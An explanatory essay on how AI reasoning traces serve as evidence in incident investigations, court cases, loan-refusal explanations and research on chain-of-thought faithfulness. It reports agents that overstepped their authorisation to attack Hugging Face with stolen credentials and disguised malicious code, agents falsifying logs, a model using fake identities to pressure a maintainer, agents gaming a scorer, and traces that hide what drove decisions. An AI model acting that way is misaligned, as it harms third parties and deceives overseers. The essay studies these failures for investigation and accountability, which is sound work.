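Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only parts of it.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences it had made up between two sets of transcripts.

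Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, which led to subtler errors. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look like a routine diagnostic. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

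An agent's reasoning can similarly persuade a monitor during a run, causing it to miss an alarm. The damage is harder to contain after an incident, because a persuaded analyst selects the anecdotes and writes the summaries from which people form their view of the whole incident. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

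As a precaution, investigators can hide some known cases among the transcripts and count how many the analysts find. This would have been informative here, because the search for falsified commands missed those of the agent that founded the board. Investigators can also have one analyst describe the actions before another reads the reasoning, and use a model from a developer that had no part in the incident.

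### What the agents knew

Reasoning traces are much better evidence of what an agent knew than action logs, which often record only what it did. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

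If an agent writes that it has no permission, it had that information when it wrote the sentence, even if it had already decided what to do. Readable intent is therefore enough to show that the agent had the information, and the sentence doesn't need to have influenced its actions. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the agent lacked the information, because an agent can know something without writing it down. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. That count doesn't show how many others could have recognised that a human should know.

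The traces also showed a false belief that would have been nearly impossible to infer from the agents' actions alone. According to OpenAI, most agents had already worked out the correct answer to their task by illegitimate means, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. The agents still attacked another company because they had read the benchmark's paper and code and thought the scorer would also check their method.

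What an agent knows can change during a run. OpenAI describes one that recognised it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A single quotation could make the agent look scrupulous or misinformed, depending on whether it came from before or after that message. Investigators therefore need the whole sequence, including messages from other agents.

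Quotations can also mislead readers about how common a behavior is. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined in.

After its own incident in the same month, UK AISI found it harder to establish what its agents had known. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on July 28, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute's technical paper, quoted in Simon Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found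 no resulting harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, UK AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional test. The answer affects how we should judge the behaviour, because attacking a developer the agent thinks is imaginary is a different mistake from knowingly attacking a real one.

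The prompt can make this even harder to judge. In separate incidents that Anthropic reported, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. If Claude wrote that nothing around it was real, it may have been repeating its instructions, making an excuse, or both.

### Why the agents acted

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and tag every motive the agents expressed. The analysts tagged 97 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks, so at least 86 received both tags. They tagged 21 as wanting to help other agents.

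The analysts then chose a main motive for each agent. It involved the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

OpenAI calls agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes their efforts to satisfy the imagined scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Both accounts draw on similar records, and reading more of them is unlikely to settle which is right, because an agent may list several reasons and act on only one, or act on something it never mentions.

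Researchers could separate the two by taking an agent at the point where it discovers the board and telling it truthfully that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agent then submits the answer it already has and does not attack Hugging Face, its false belief about the scorer was a cause of the attack. The agent would still be cheating, so correcting the belief would not be an adequate remedy.

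The investigators could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This was sensible for security, but it meant the investigators could only infer the motive from text. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but a result for Sol might not hold for the model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had solved before the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). This makes impossible tasks a very plausible cause of the attack, but it doesn't prove that they caused it. Agents with such tasks may also have run for longer, and OpenAI found that agents using a great deal of reasoning drove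 most of the incident.

### Testing a motive by replay

A replay tests a suspected reason by putting the model back in the situation with that reason changed. It has four steps:

1. Choose a point in the stored transcript shortly before the decision.
2. Restore everything the model had seen up to that point and let it continue many times, to find out how often it repeats the behaviour.
3. Change one fact, and run it the same number of times again.
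4. Compare the two rates.

The comparison applies to the decision as a whole. If the rate falls, the changed fact affected the decision, whether or not the original trace mentioned it. The method therefore provides causal evidence even when the trace is post hoc.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, October 2026) examined why Mythos 5 had attacked, and Anthropic planned its own assessment. A replay is a good way to test one possible explanation, that the model thought its target was fictional. Researchers would tell the model that the target is a real person with no connection to the test, and count how often it still attacks. They could also ask it separately whether such an attack would be harmful. If the model recognised the harm and attacked just as often after being told the target was real, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

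Such a result would be better evidence about the motive than anything the model wrote during the original run. If the attack rate stayed the same without the excuse of a fictional test, that would suggest the excuse made little difference, even though a reader of the original trace might have accepted it as the explanation.

An unchanged rate would still have an important weakness as evidence, because the model may not believe researchers when they say the target is real. It might take the statement as part of a test. Researchers can read the traces to see whether the model accepted the statement, but they shouldn't simply compare the runs where it did with the runs where it didn't. Those runs may differ in other ways, so the comparison would no longer be a controlled experiment.

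The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose a newer model attacks less often in the same replay, but writes more often that it is in a test. It may attack less because it is better behaved in general, or only because it suspects a test.

Sample size also matters, especially when a replay finds no change. Suppose a model attacks in about half of its runs, and researchers run each version 100 times. Chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.14), so researchers could easily miss a real drop of 10 points.

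A replay that changes one fact at a time can also miss causes that back each other up. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tags for both main motives. Suppose a replay produced these invented attack rates:

| | Agent does not know the scorer's rules | Agent knows the scorer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has no solution | 60% | 58% |
| Agent has a solution | 57% | 5% |

Explaining the scorer's rules lowers the attack rate by 2 points, and supplying a solution lowers it by 3, but doing both nearly ends the attacks. An investigator who tested each change only separately would dismiss both motives. When a trace mentions several reasons, researchers should therefore test combinations of them.

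The starting point of the replay also affects the result. If researchers cut the transcript just before the attack, it contains pages of the model's own planning, and the model may continue from that planning regardless of any new fact it learns. If they cut it earlier, the fact has more chance to affect what the model does, but the model may never reach the same situation. Once a run departs from the original, the stored replies from websites and other software no longer fit, so researchers have to simulate new ones. An attack by 700 agents reacting to each other is even harder to replay. Researchers could replay one agent's encounter with a frozen copy of the board, but that wouldn't reproduce how the agents reacted to each other.

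### What would have prevented it

The most useful fix may not depend on the agent's motive. A stronger sandbox would have stopped agents whether they were trying to get the scorer's code or solutions. Investigators can test such a fix without deciding which explanation is right.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is causal evidence that the prompt and software together help prevent such compromises, but because OpenAI changed both at once, it doesn't show which of them mattered or why. Someone trying to explain the attack needs to know this, though a company that can use both in its tests may not.

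Investigators have to look at training to explain where the tendency came from. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data for similar incidents, and retrain models with parts of the data removed. Retraining would provide the strongest evidence because it directly changes the suspected cause, but it would be very expensive at this scale.

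### Which records to keep

Carson Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for such investigations in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* in August 2025. They divide causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions on a web page), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. They ask developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep this material and make it available to investigators on request.

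The Hugging Face attack probably had causes of all three kinds. Training had reinforced probing, the context included impossible tasks and messages from other agents, and the agents misunderstood the scorer. The investigation also showed which missing records cause the most trouble:

| Record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Raw traces of every run, including runs that look innocent | A set chosen for suspicious signs held only about 30% of the relevant activity |
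| The exact time of each action | Investigators otherwise have to estimate the order of events |
| Network and command logs on a separate machine | Agents can falsify or lose the records within their reach |
| Prompts, settings, tools and a copy of the environment | A replay has to start from the same situation |
| The exact version of the model | Nobody can test a motive on a model that nobody can run |
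| Training data and earlier versions of the model | These can show when the behaviour first appeared |

Transcripts have to be kept long enough for investigators to use them. OpenAI traces the first message-board entry to May 12, and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, 69 days later. A company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have lost the earliest ones by then. UK AISI had kept its transcripts, so after its incident it could scan around 40,000 of them for similar behaviour that had gone unnoticed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

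Businesses that use a commercial model often can't keep the raw reasoning traces, which are the most important record, because they see only a summary of the reasoning or none at all. They should find out before an incident how long the developer stores the traces and who may read them afterwards. A summary may help them find leads, but it is weak evidence of what the agent knew.

Outsiders must also be able to use the records a developer keeps. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read raw traces but allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning in the public report, so readers must rely on paraphrases for the rest. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of incidents at Anthropic. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks.

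### Traces as evidence of intent

Investigators' findings may also be used in court. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, and that the law has traditionally held a technology's operator responsible. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says that a person has to hack a website knowingly to break the law, but that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

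An agent's trace reveals little about what people at a company knew. Records of staff decisions are much better evidence. OpenAI states that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know of the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Someone trying to show that the company was careless would probably start with what staff knew, and would need the agents' reasoning mainly to show what the warning signs meant.

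The agent's own purpose matters if the law attributes its conduct to a person or company. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a proposal by Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a Stanford fellow. They point out that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent, because courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Under their proposal, which is not yet a legal test, a court would consider how far the system exceeded its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how well anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it was used.

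On this view, a post-hoc trace can support a finding of intent, but how strongly depends on the finding. A plain statement in the trace that the agent lacked permission is good evidence that it had this information, even if the statement had no influence on the action. A stated intention to deceive someone is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because the model might have produced it alongside the act without acting on it. A court would then want conduct that fits the stated purpose, such as the harmless-looking description on the malicious code, and ideally a replay in which the behaviour changes when the supposed purpose no longer applies.

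A reasoning trace that makes an agent look innocent deserves less weight than one that incriminates it, because some models can now leave out damaging material. But an incriminating trace isn't conclusive either, because models don't face the consequences that usually deter people from confessing to things they haven't done. Before relying on a model's admissions, a court should know how often that model admits to things it didn't do.

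In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Their case is strongest where the conduct is ambiguous. If an agent leaves a flaw in a payment system, its reasoning trace may be the only evidence of whether the flaw was sabotage or a mistake, whereas breaking into another company's servers is clearly wrong even without a trace.

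But accountability doesn't always require proof of intent. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal from Jordi Weinstock and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to treat AI systems somewhat as the law treats dogs. They would consider how dangerous a system is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it. The owner of a dangerous dog can be liable without proof of what the dog intended, and compensation for Hugging Face could work the same way. Legible reasoning would still help show which company's agent did the damage and how to prevent a recurrence.

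Weinstock also warns that when one task passes through thousands of agents, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this, since it took six days and required a lot of computing power and analysts that the investigators did not fully trust. But the investigators also traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them, which would have been impossible without the transcripts.

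Using traces in court would give developers a reason to store fewer of them, or to train models whose reasoning reveals less. A legal duty to keep raw traces would deal with the storage problem, particularly if courts could hold deliberate deletion against the company. But a company could keep all its traces and still have trained its model to write nothing useful in them, so investigators would also need records of which graders received the model's reasoning during training.

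## Explaining a single decision to the person it affects

When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person usually wants to know what would have changed the outcome. The answer affects whether they pay off a credit card, correct a mistake in their file, apply elsewhere or complain. Explaining a decision depends more on causal faithfulness than any other use of a trace does. An applicant who acts on a false reason wastes the effort, whereas a monitor can still catch misbehaviour from a trace that gives a false reason.

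The applicant also has very little evidence beyond one decision and one letter and, unlike an investigator, cannot read logs or rerun the model.

### A refusal that cites income

Suppose a bank uses a reasoning model to assess loan applications. An applicant who earns €2,900 a month asks for €12,000, and the model recommends refusal. Its trace reads, "Income of €2,900 leaves too little after rent and existing repayments." The arithmetic is right, and a loan officer would find the reason ordinary.

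The bank then runs four versions of the application 50 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 46 (92%) |
| Income raised to €3,500 | 44 (88%) |
| Postcode changed to the next district | 9 (18%) |
| Both changes | 8 (16%) |

An extra €600 a month lowers the refusal rate by 4 percentage points. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the income change may have had no effect. Changing the postcode lowers the rate by 74 points.

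A letter based on the trace would give low income as the reason for the refusal, which would leave the applicant worse off than a letter that gave no reason. She might work extra shifts for a year, apply again from the same address and be refused again. She also wouldn't learn that she may have grounds for complaint, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

Every statement in the trace is true, so reading it more carefully would not have helped the bank. The model may have calculated the applicant's income after rent. But the same income usually led to approval in the next district, so income doesn't explain why this application failed. The bank could only discover this by testing a hypothetical application with the same income but a different district.

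A higher income might still have changed the decision. If the model would have approved the loan at €5,000 a month, "your income was too low" is true in a sense, but it would mislead an applicant who thought it meant slightly too low. A useful explanation therefore has to include how large a change would have been enough.

### How often traces disclose what changed the answer

Much of the evidence comes from tests that plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on a new question even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. It also gives the best-known figures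 from 2025, from the Anthropic test by Chen and colleagues that METR later rebuilt with harder clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Those models are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each kind of hint, and the hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of influenced answers whose trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some models therefore disclose hints more often than the older ones did, but even the best one failed to mention the hint in about one in ten of the answers it influenced.

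Small differences between these rates mean little, because in earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people only 53.9% of the time.

Another of Young's results matters more to an applicant, who normally sees the model's answer but not its reasoning trace. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then systematically suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the trace. The search also counts hints that the model mentioned only to dismiss. In any case, a bank that builds its letters from the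 model's answer would lose most of the acknowledgements.

In a real application, the deciding detail is also less conspicuous than a planted hint. A postcode, for example, sits in a form or credit file that the model often retrieves with a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested how much this matters on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models advised on questions such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They were given either a plain summary of the user's leanings or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which they had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

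Gema and colleagues then calculated what share of the answers that followed the user's leaning had a trace recording a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, this share was lower when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and lower when the model had to infer the leaning. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also calculated what share of all answers followed the leaning without the trace recording that decision. On this second measure, telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap between the user's message and the tool by at most 7 points.

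Both measures are stricter than the usual hint test because they don't count a trace as disclosing the leaning if it mentions the leaning without stating an intention to act on it. Political leanings are also different from credit risk. But every model showed the same pattern, so a bank should expect its traces to disclose less than the published hint tests suggest.

### Opposite arguments from the same facts

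In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions. They had a language model read a few applications and suggest details that might sway a decision, such as gender, religion or a formal tone. For each detail, they made two versions of every application, one with the detail and one without it or with its opposite. They then looked for details that shifted the decisions but seldom appeared in the traces as a reason.

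In one loan application, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, even though all the financial details stayed the same. In one trace, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. In the other, it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either trace, and a loan officer who saw only one of them would have had no reason to object to it.

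Across 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In cases where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. Five of the seven models also favoured women in the loan task, but their responses did not disclose this. The researchers warn that the direction of such effects may partly reflect other features of the test applications.

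Grok 4.1 Fast's output mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models' did. In loan cases, it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a statement is a kind of disclosure, but only comparing decisions in which the detail varies can show that it was irrelevant.

These results are good evidence about a model's decisions as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any one applicant. The researchers ran each version of an application only once, so some decisions would have flipped by chance. Their statistical test compares the number of flips in each direction, so we can estimate those numbers from the published effect and p-value. Roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 the other way. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, religion accounts for only about 90 of the 220.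 A bank would have to run an applicant's file many times to know whether religion changed her result.

Models can also justify contradictory answers without any planted detail. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models pairs of questions in which one correct answer had to be yes and the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the reversed question 126 times out of 200. In the example the researchers print, it argued instead that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

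The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this strict measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on about 13% of 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%, or two pairs. They acknowledge that the order of the names might instead cause the errors by affecting which facts a model recalls. They favour rationalisation as the explanation partly because they could detect some of the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

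The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they measure only a tendency to favour yes or no, not how often a name or postcode sways a decision. A bank can still use the method by asking the model both whether to approve a loan and whether to refuse it. If the model answers no to both and supports each answer with a different argument, neither argument belongs in the letter to the applicant.

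### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not an explanation. They found 244 papers that treat it as one, many of them about decisions with serious consequences. Of the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 (38%) treated a trace as an explanation, as did 17 of 27 on autonomous systems (63%). One of the four papers on law did too, but four papers are too few to infer much about that field.

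Barez and colleagues set three requirements for a faithful explanation. The reasoning must be sound, the stated reasons must have affected the conclusion, and the explanation must include all the relevant causes. To test whether a reason had an effect, they suggest replacing it with its opposite. If the conclusion stays the same, the reason was irrelevant. In the loan example, the stated reason barely affects the decision when the applicant earns €600 more, and the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the postcode. They do not require a trace to match the model's computation step by step, and they support using traces to communicate as long as somebody checks them.

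Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. Their best argument uses **causal mediation analysis**, which separates influence that passes through the trace from influence that bypasses it.

In the loan example, let *x* be the application with the neighbouring postcode and *c* the trace that the model writes for it. Let *x′* be the application with the real postcode and *c′* its trace. The probability of refusal given an application and a trace is *p*. Then

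direct effect = *p*(*x′*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c′*) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The bank measures the direct effect by changing the postcode but making the model answer from the original trace. It measures the indirect effect by keeping the original postcode and substituting the trace written for the other postcode. Suppose *p*(*x*, *c*) is 18%, *p*(*x′*, *c*) is 28% and *p*(*x*, *c′*) is 75%. The direct effect is then 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 57. They add up to 67 points, less than the total effect of 74, because the postcode and the trace can reinforce each other.

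On these invented figures, most of the postcode's influence passes through a trace that discusses only income. The real postcode leads the model to describe the income as too low, which leads to the refusal. Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind. When the hint was a professor's opinion, traces that never mentioned it still made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models they tested. More of the hint's influence generally bypassed the trace when the prompt's metadata stated the answer.

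Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Some traces classed as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it. They repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

If the text does carry the postcode's influence, an engineer learns that editing the text would change the decision. That doesn't help the applicant, because she couldn't tell from the text that the postcode mattered, whether the trace counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete.

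### What EU law requires

Two EU laws give people rights to an explanation. One, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has special rules for decisions made by automated means alone. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles people affected by such decisions to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A bank would get that information from reruns like those in the loan example, not from a trace.

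Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, while Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a human takes part. The EU's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide them, so the bank can't simply refer the applicant to the model's developer.

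It is less clear when this right takes effect. Under the EU's *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not a listed exception, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are, and for Annex III systems they apply only from 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that the right already exists because Annex III lists the systems concerned. A bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. It is safer for applicants to assume the later date and for banks to assume the earlier one.

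According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Annex III includes creditworthiness assessments. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank's existing system might stay outside it for years. Medical devices come under a different annex, for which the date is 2 August 2028. Since Article 86 refers only to Annex III, it may not give a patient the right to an explanation of a decision based on a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

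A trace alone would be a poor way to comply with Article 86. It doesn't describe the AI system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule the recommendation or ever does. It may suggest the main elements of the decision, but the bank can't tell from the text whether those are the right ones. The article doesn't require a particular test, but it would be hard to call an explanation meaningful if it named income when the postcode had decided the case.

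### Checking an explanation before the applicant sees it

A bank can treat the trace as a list of possible reasons and test them on the applicant's own file:

1. **Repeat the original decision.** Run the unchanged application about 50 times with the same model, prompt and settings. If the model refuses it in only 28 of 50 runs, the outcome was close to a coin toss. A person should then decide the case.
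2. **Vary each factor that the trace cites.** Use changes that are realistic for the applicant, and try several sizes to find out how much would have been enough.
3. **Vary factors that the trace doesn't cite.** These should include the name, sex, age, postcode and anything else that could stand in for a protected characteristic. A second model can suggest more, as in *Biases in the Blind Spot*.
4. **Make a change that shouldn't matter**, such as a new reference number. If this moves the refusal rate too, the model is unstable and the other results are suspect.
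5. **Report only the factors that changed the decision**, with the size of the change.

The model must write a new trace in every run. If the bank changed the postcode but kept the old trace, it would measure only the direct effect, which was 10 points in the example, and miss the larger effect that the postcode has through the trace.

Each edit should change one thing everywhere it appears. A new postcode achieves little if the old town is still in the employer's address. Automated edits often change something else too, and Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate details for this reason. Recording the model's confidence as well as its decision also helps, because an applicant's name might bring her much closer to refusal without changing the outcome. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which audits mortgage decisions by varying racially coded names, measures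 both.

Testing many factors produces false positives. If a bank tests 20 irrelevant factors and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent cause (1 − 0.95²⁰). The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each. If changing one factor at a time never changes the decision, the bank should change the most plausible ones in pairs, in case either factor in a pair is enough to produce the decision.

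This procedure is already practical on a large scale. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent finds odd behaviour in another model and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program, and in 26 of 30 runs it misstated the range of random numbers that one function could return. The function's misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs.

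An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1–2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model. A bank that refuses 10,000 applications a year could check them all for $10,000–20,000 with the more expensive model, though testing many factors on every application would cost more.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their agent's explanations are often compelling but that many are probably partly wrong, so they treat only the measured results of the experiments as reliable. A bank should likewise base its letter on the refusal rates, not on another model's account of them.

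They also tested whether an AI agent could predict these results without running the experiments. The agent had the transcript and one of three tools that read a model's activations. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions of which edits would change the behaviour. The tools often picked up both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. For now, a bank has no good substitute for changing the application and running the model again.

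What the bank does next depends on the factors that survive:

| Result of the check | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| A cited factor changes the decision | Report it, with the amount that would have been enough |
| A cited factor makes no difference | Leave it out of the letter |
| An uncited but legitimate factor changes the decision | Add it to the letter |
| A protected characteristic, or something that stands in for one, changes the decision | Withdraw the decision, have a person reconsider the case and look for others like it |
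| Nothing tested changes the decision | Admit that the reason is unknown and have a person decide |

In the loan example, the bank should not tell the applicant that she would have got the loan in the next district. That explanation would be accurate, but the bank shouldn't stand by the decision it explains.

Varying the application helps explain the model's recommendation, but the bank may have decided for a different reason. If a loan officer read the recommendation and then refused the loan because of a fraud warning, this check would give the wrong explanation. The bank also needs a record of what the officer saw and did.

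### When readability also matters

An explanation that passes these tests must also make sense to the person who receives it. "Your revolving utilisation exceeded the threshold" may be accurate, but many applicants couldn't act on it. "If you had owed €1,500 less on your credit cards, our system would probably have recommended the loan" gives the same reason in a form they can use. The staff who draw up the list of factors to test need to be able to read the trace, but the applicant doesn't, because the bank can write the explanation itself.

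A readable trace can also help an applicant by exposing a factual mistake. If it lists two missed payments in March and she has never missed one, she can ask the bank to correct her file, even if she doesn't know whether the error affected the decision. This is a good reason to show applicants the facts in a trace, as long as the bank doesn't present them as its reasons for the decision.

A diagnosis differs from a loan refusal because other evidence can show whether it is right. Suppose a model diagnoses anaemia and its trace cites a low haemoglobin level. A doctor can check the blood test and confirm the diagnosis even if the model reached it in some other way, so a clear and medically sound argument is enough for checking the diagnosis. But if the patient asks whether the model would have taken her symptoms more seriously in a man, she can't find out from that argument. The clinic would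 have to change the sex in her record and run the case again, and a doctor would have to judge whether any difference was medically justified.

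## Using traces to study how models think

Researchers also read traces to learn how models reason in general. They draw three kinds of conclusion, and each needs different evidence. Suppose the coding agent's traces often contain sentences like "Fixing this means a rewrite, and deleting the test takes one command."

| Scientific claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can entertain an idea | The agent can compare the effort of a repair with that of a shortcut | A readable trace |
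| A written step drives the answer | Writing the comparison makes the agent more likely to delete the test | An experiment that changes the text |
| The trace describes the internal computation | Inside the model, a representation of effort tips the choice | Evidence from inside the model |

One clear example in a trace is enough to show that a model can entertain an idea, provided the model did not just repeat its prompt. A lack of examples is much weaker evidence that it can't. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* put open models into staged scenarios that tempt them to misbehave, and most almost never wrote that they might be in a test. Some capable models did recognise the test, but this recognition disappeared from their traces when the researchers removed instructions to reflect from the system prompt. What a model writes about therefore depends partly on what it is prompted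 to consider.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

To find out whether a sentence drives the answer, researchers can let the model write something else in its place. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a version of this with four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
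3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that start with a sentence of different meaning, as judged by a model that scores how similar two sentences are.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

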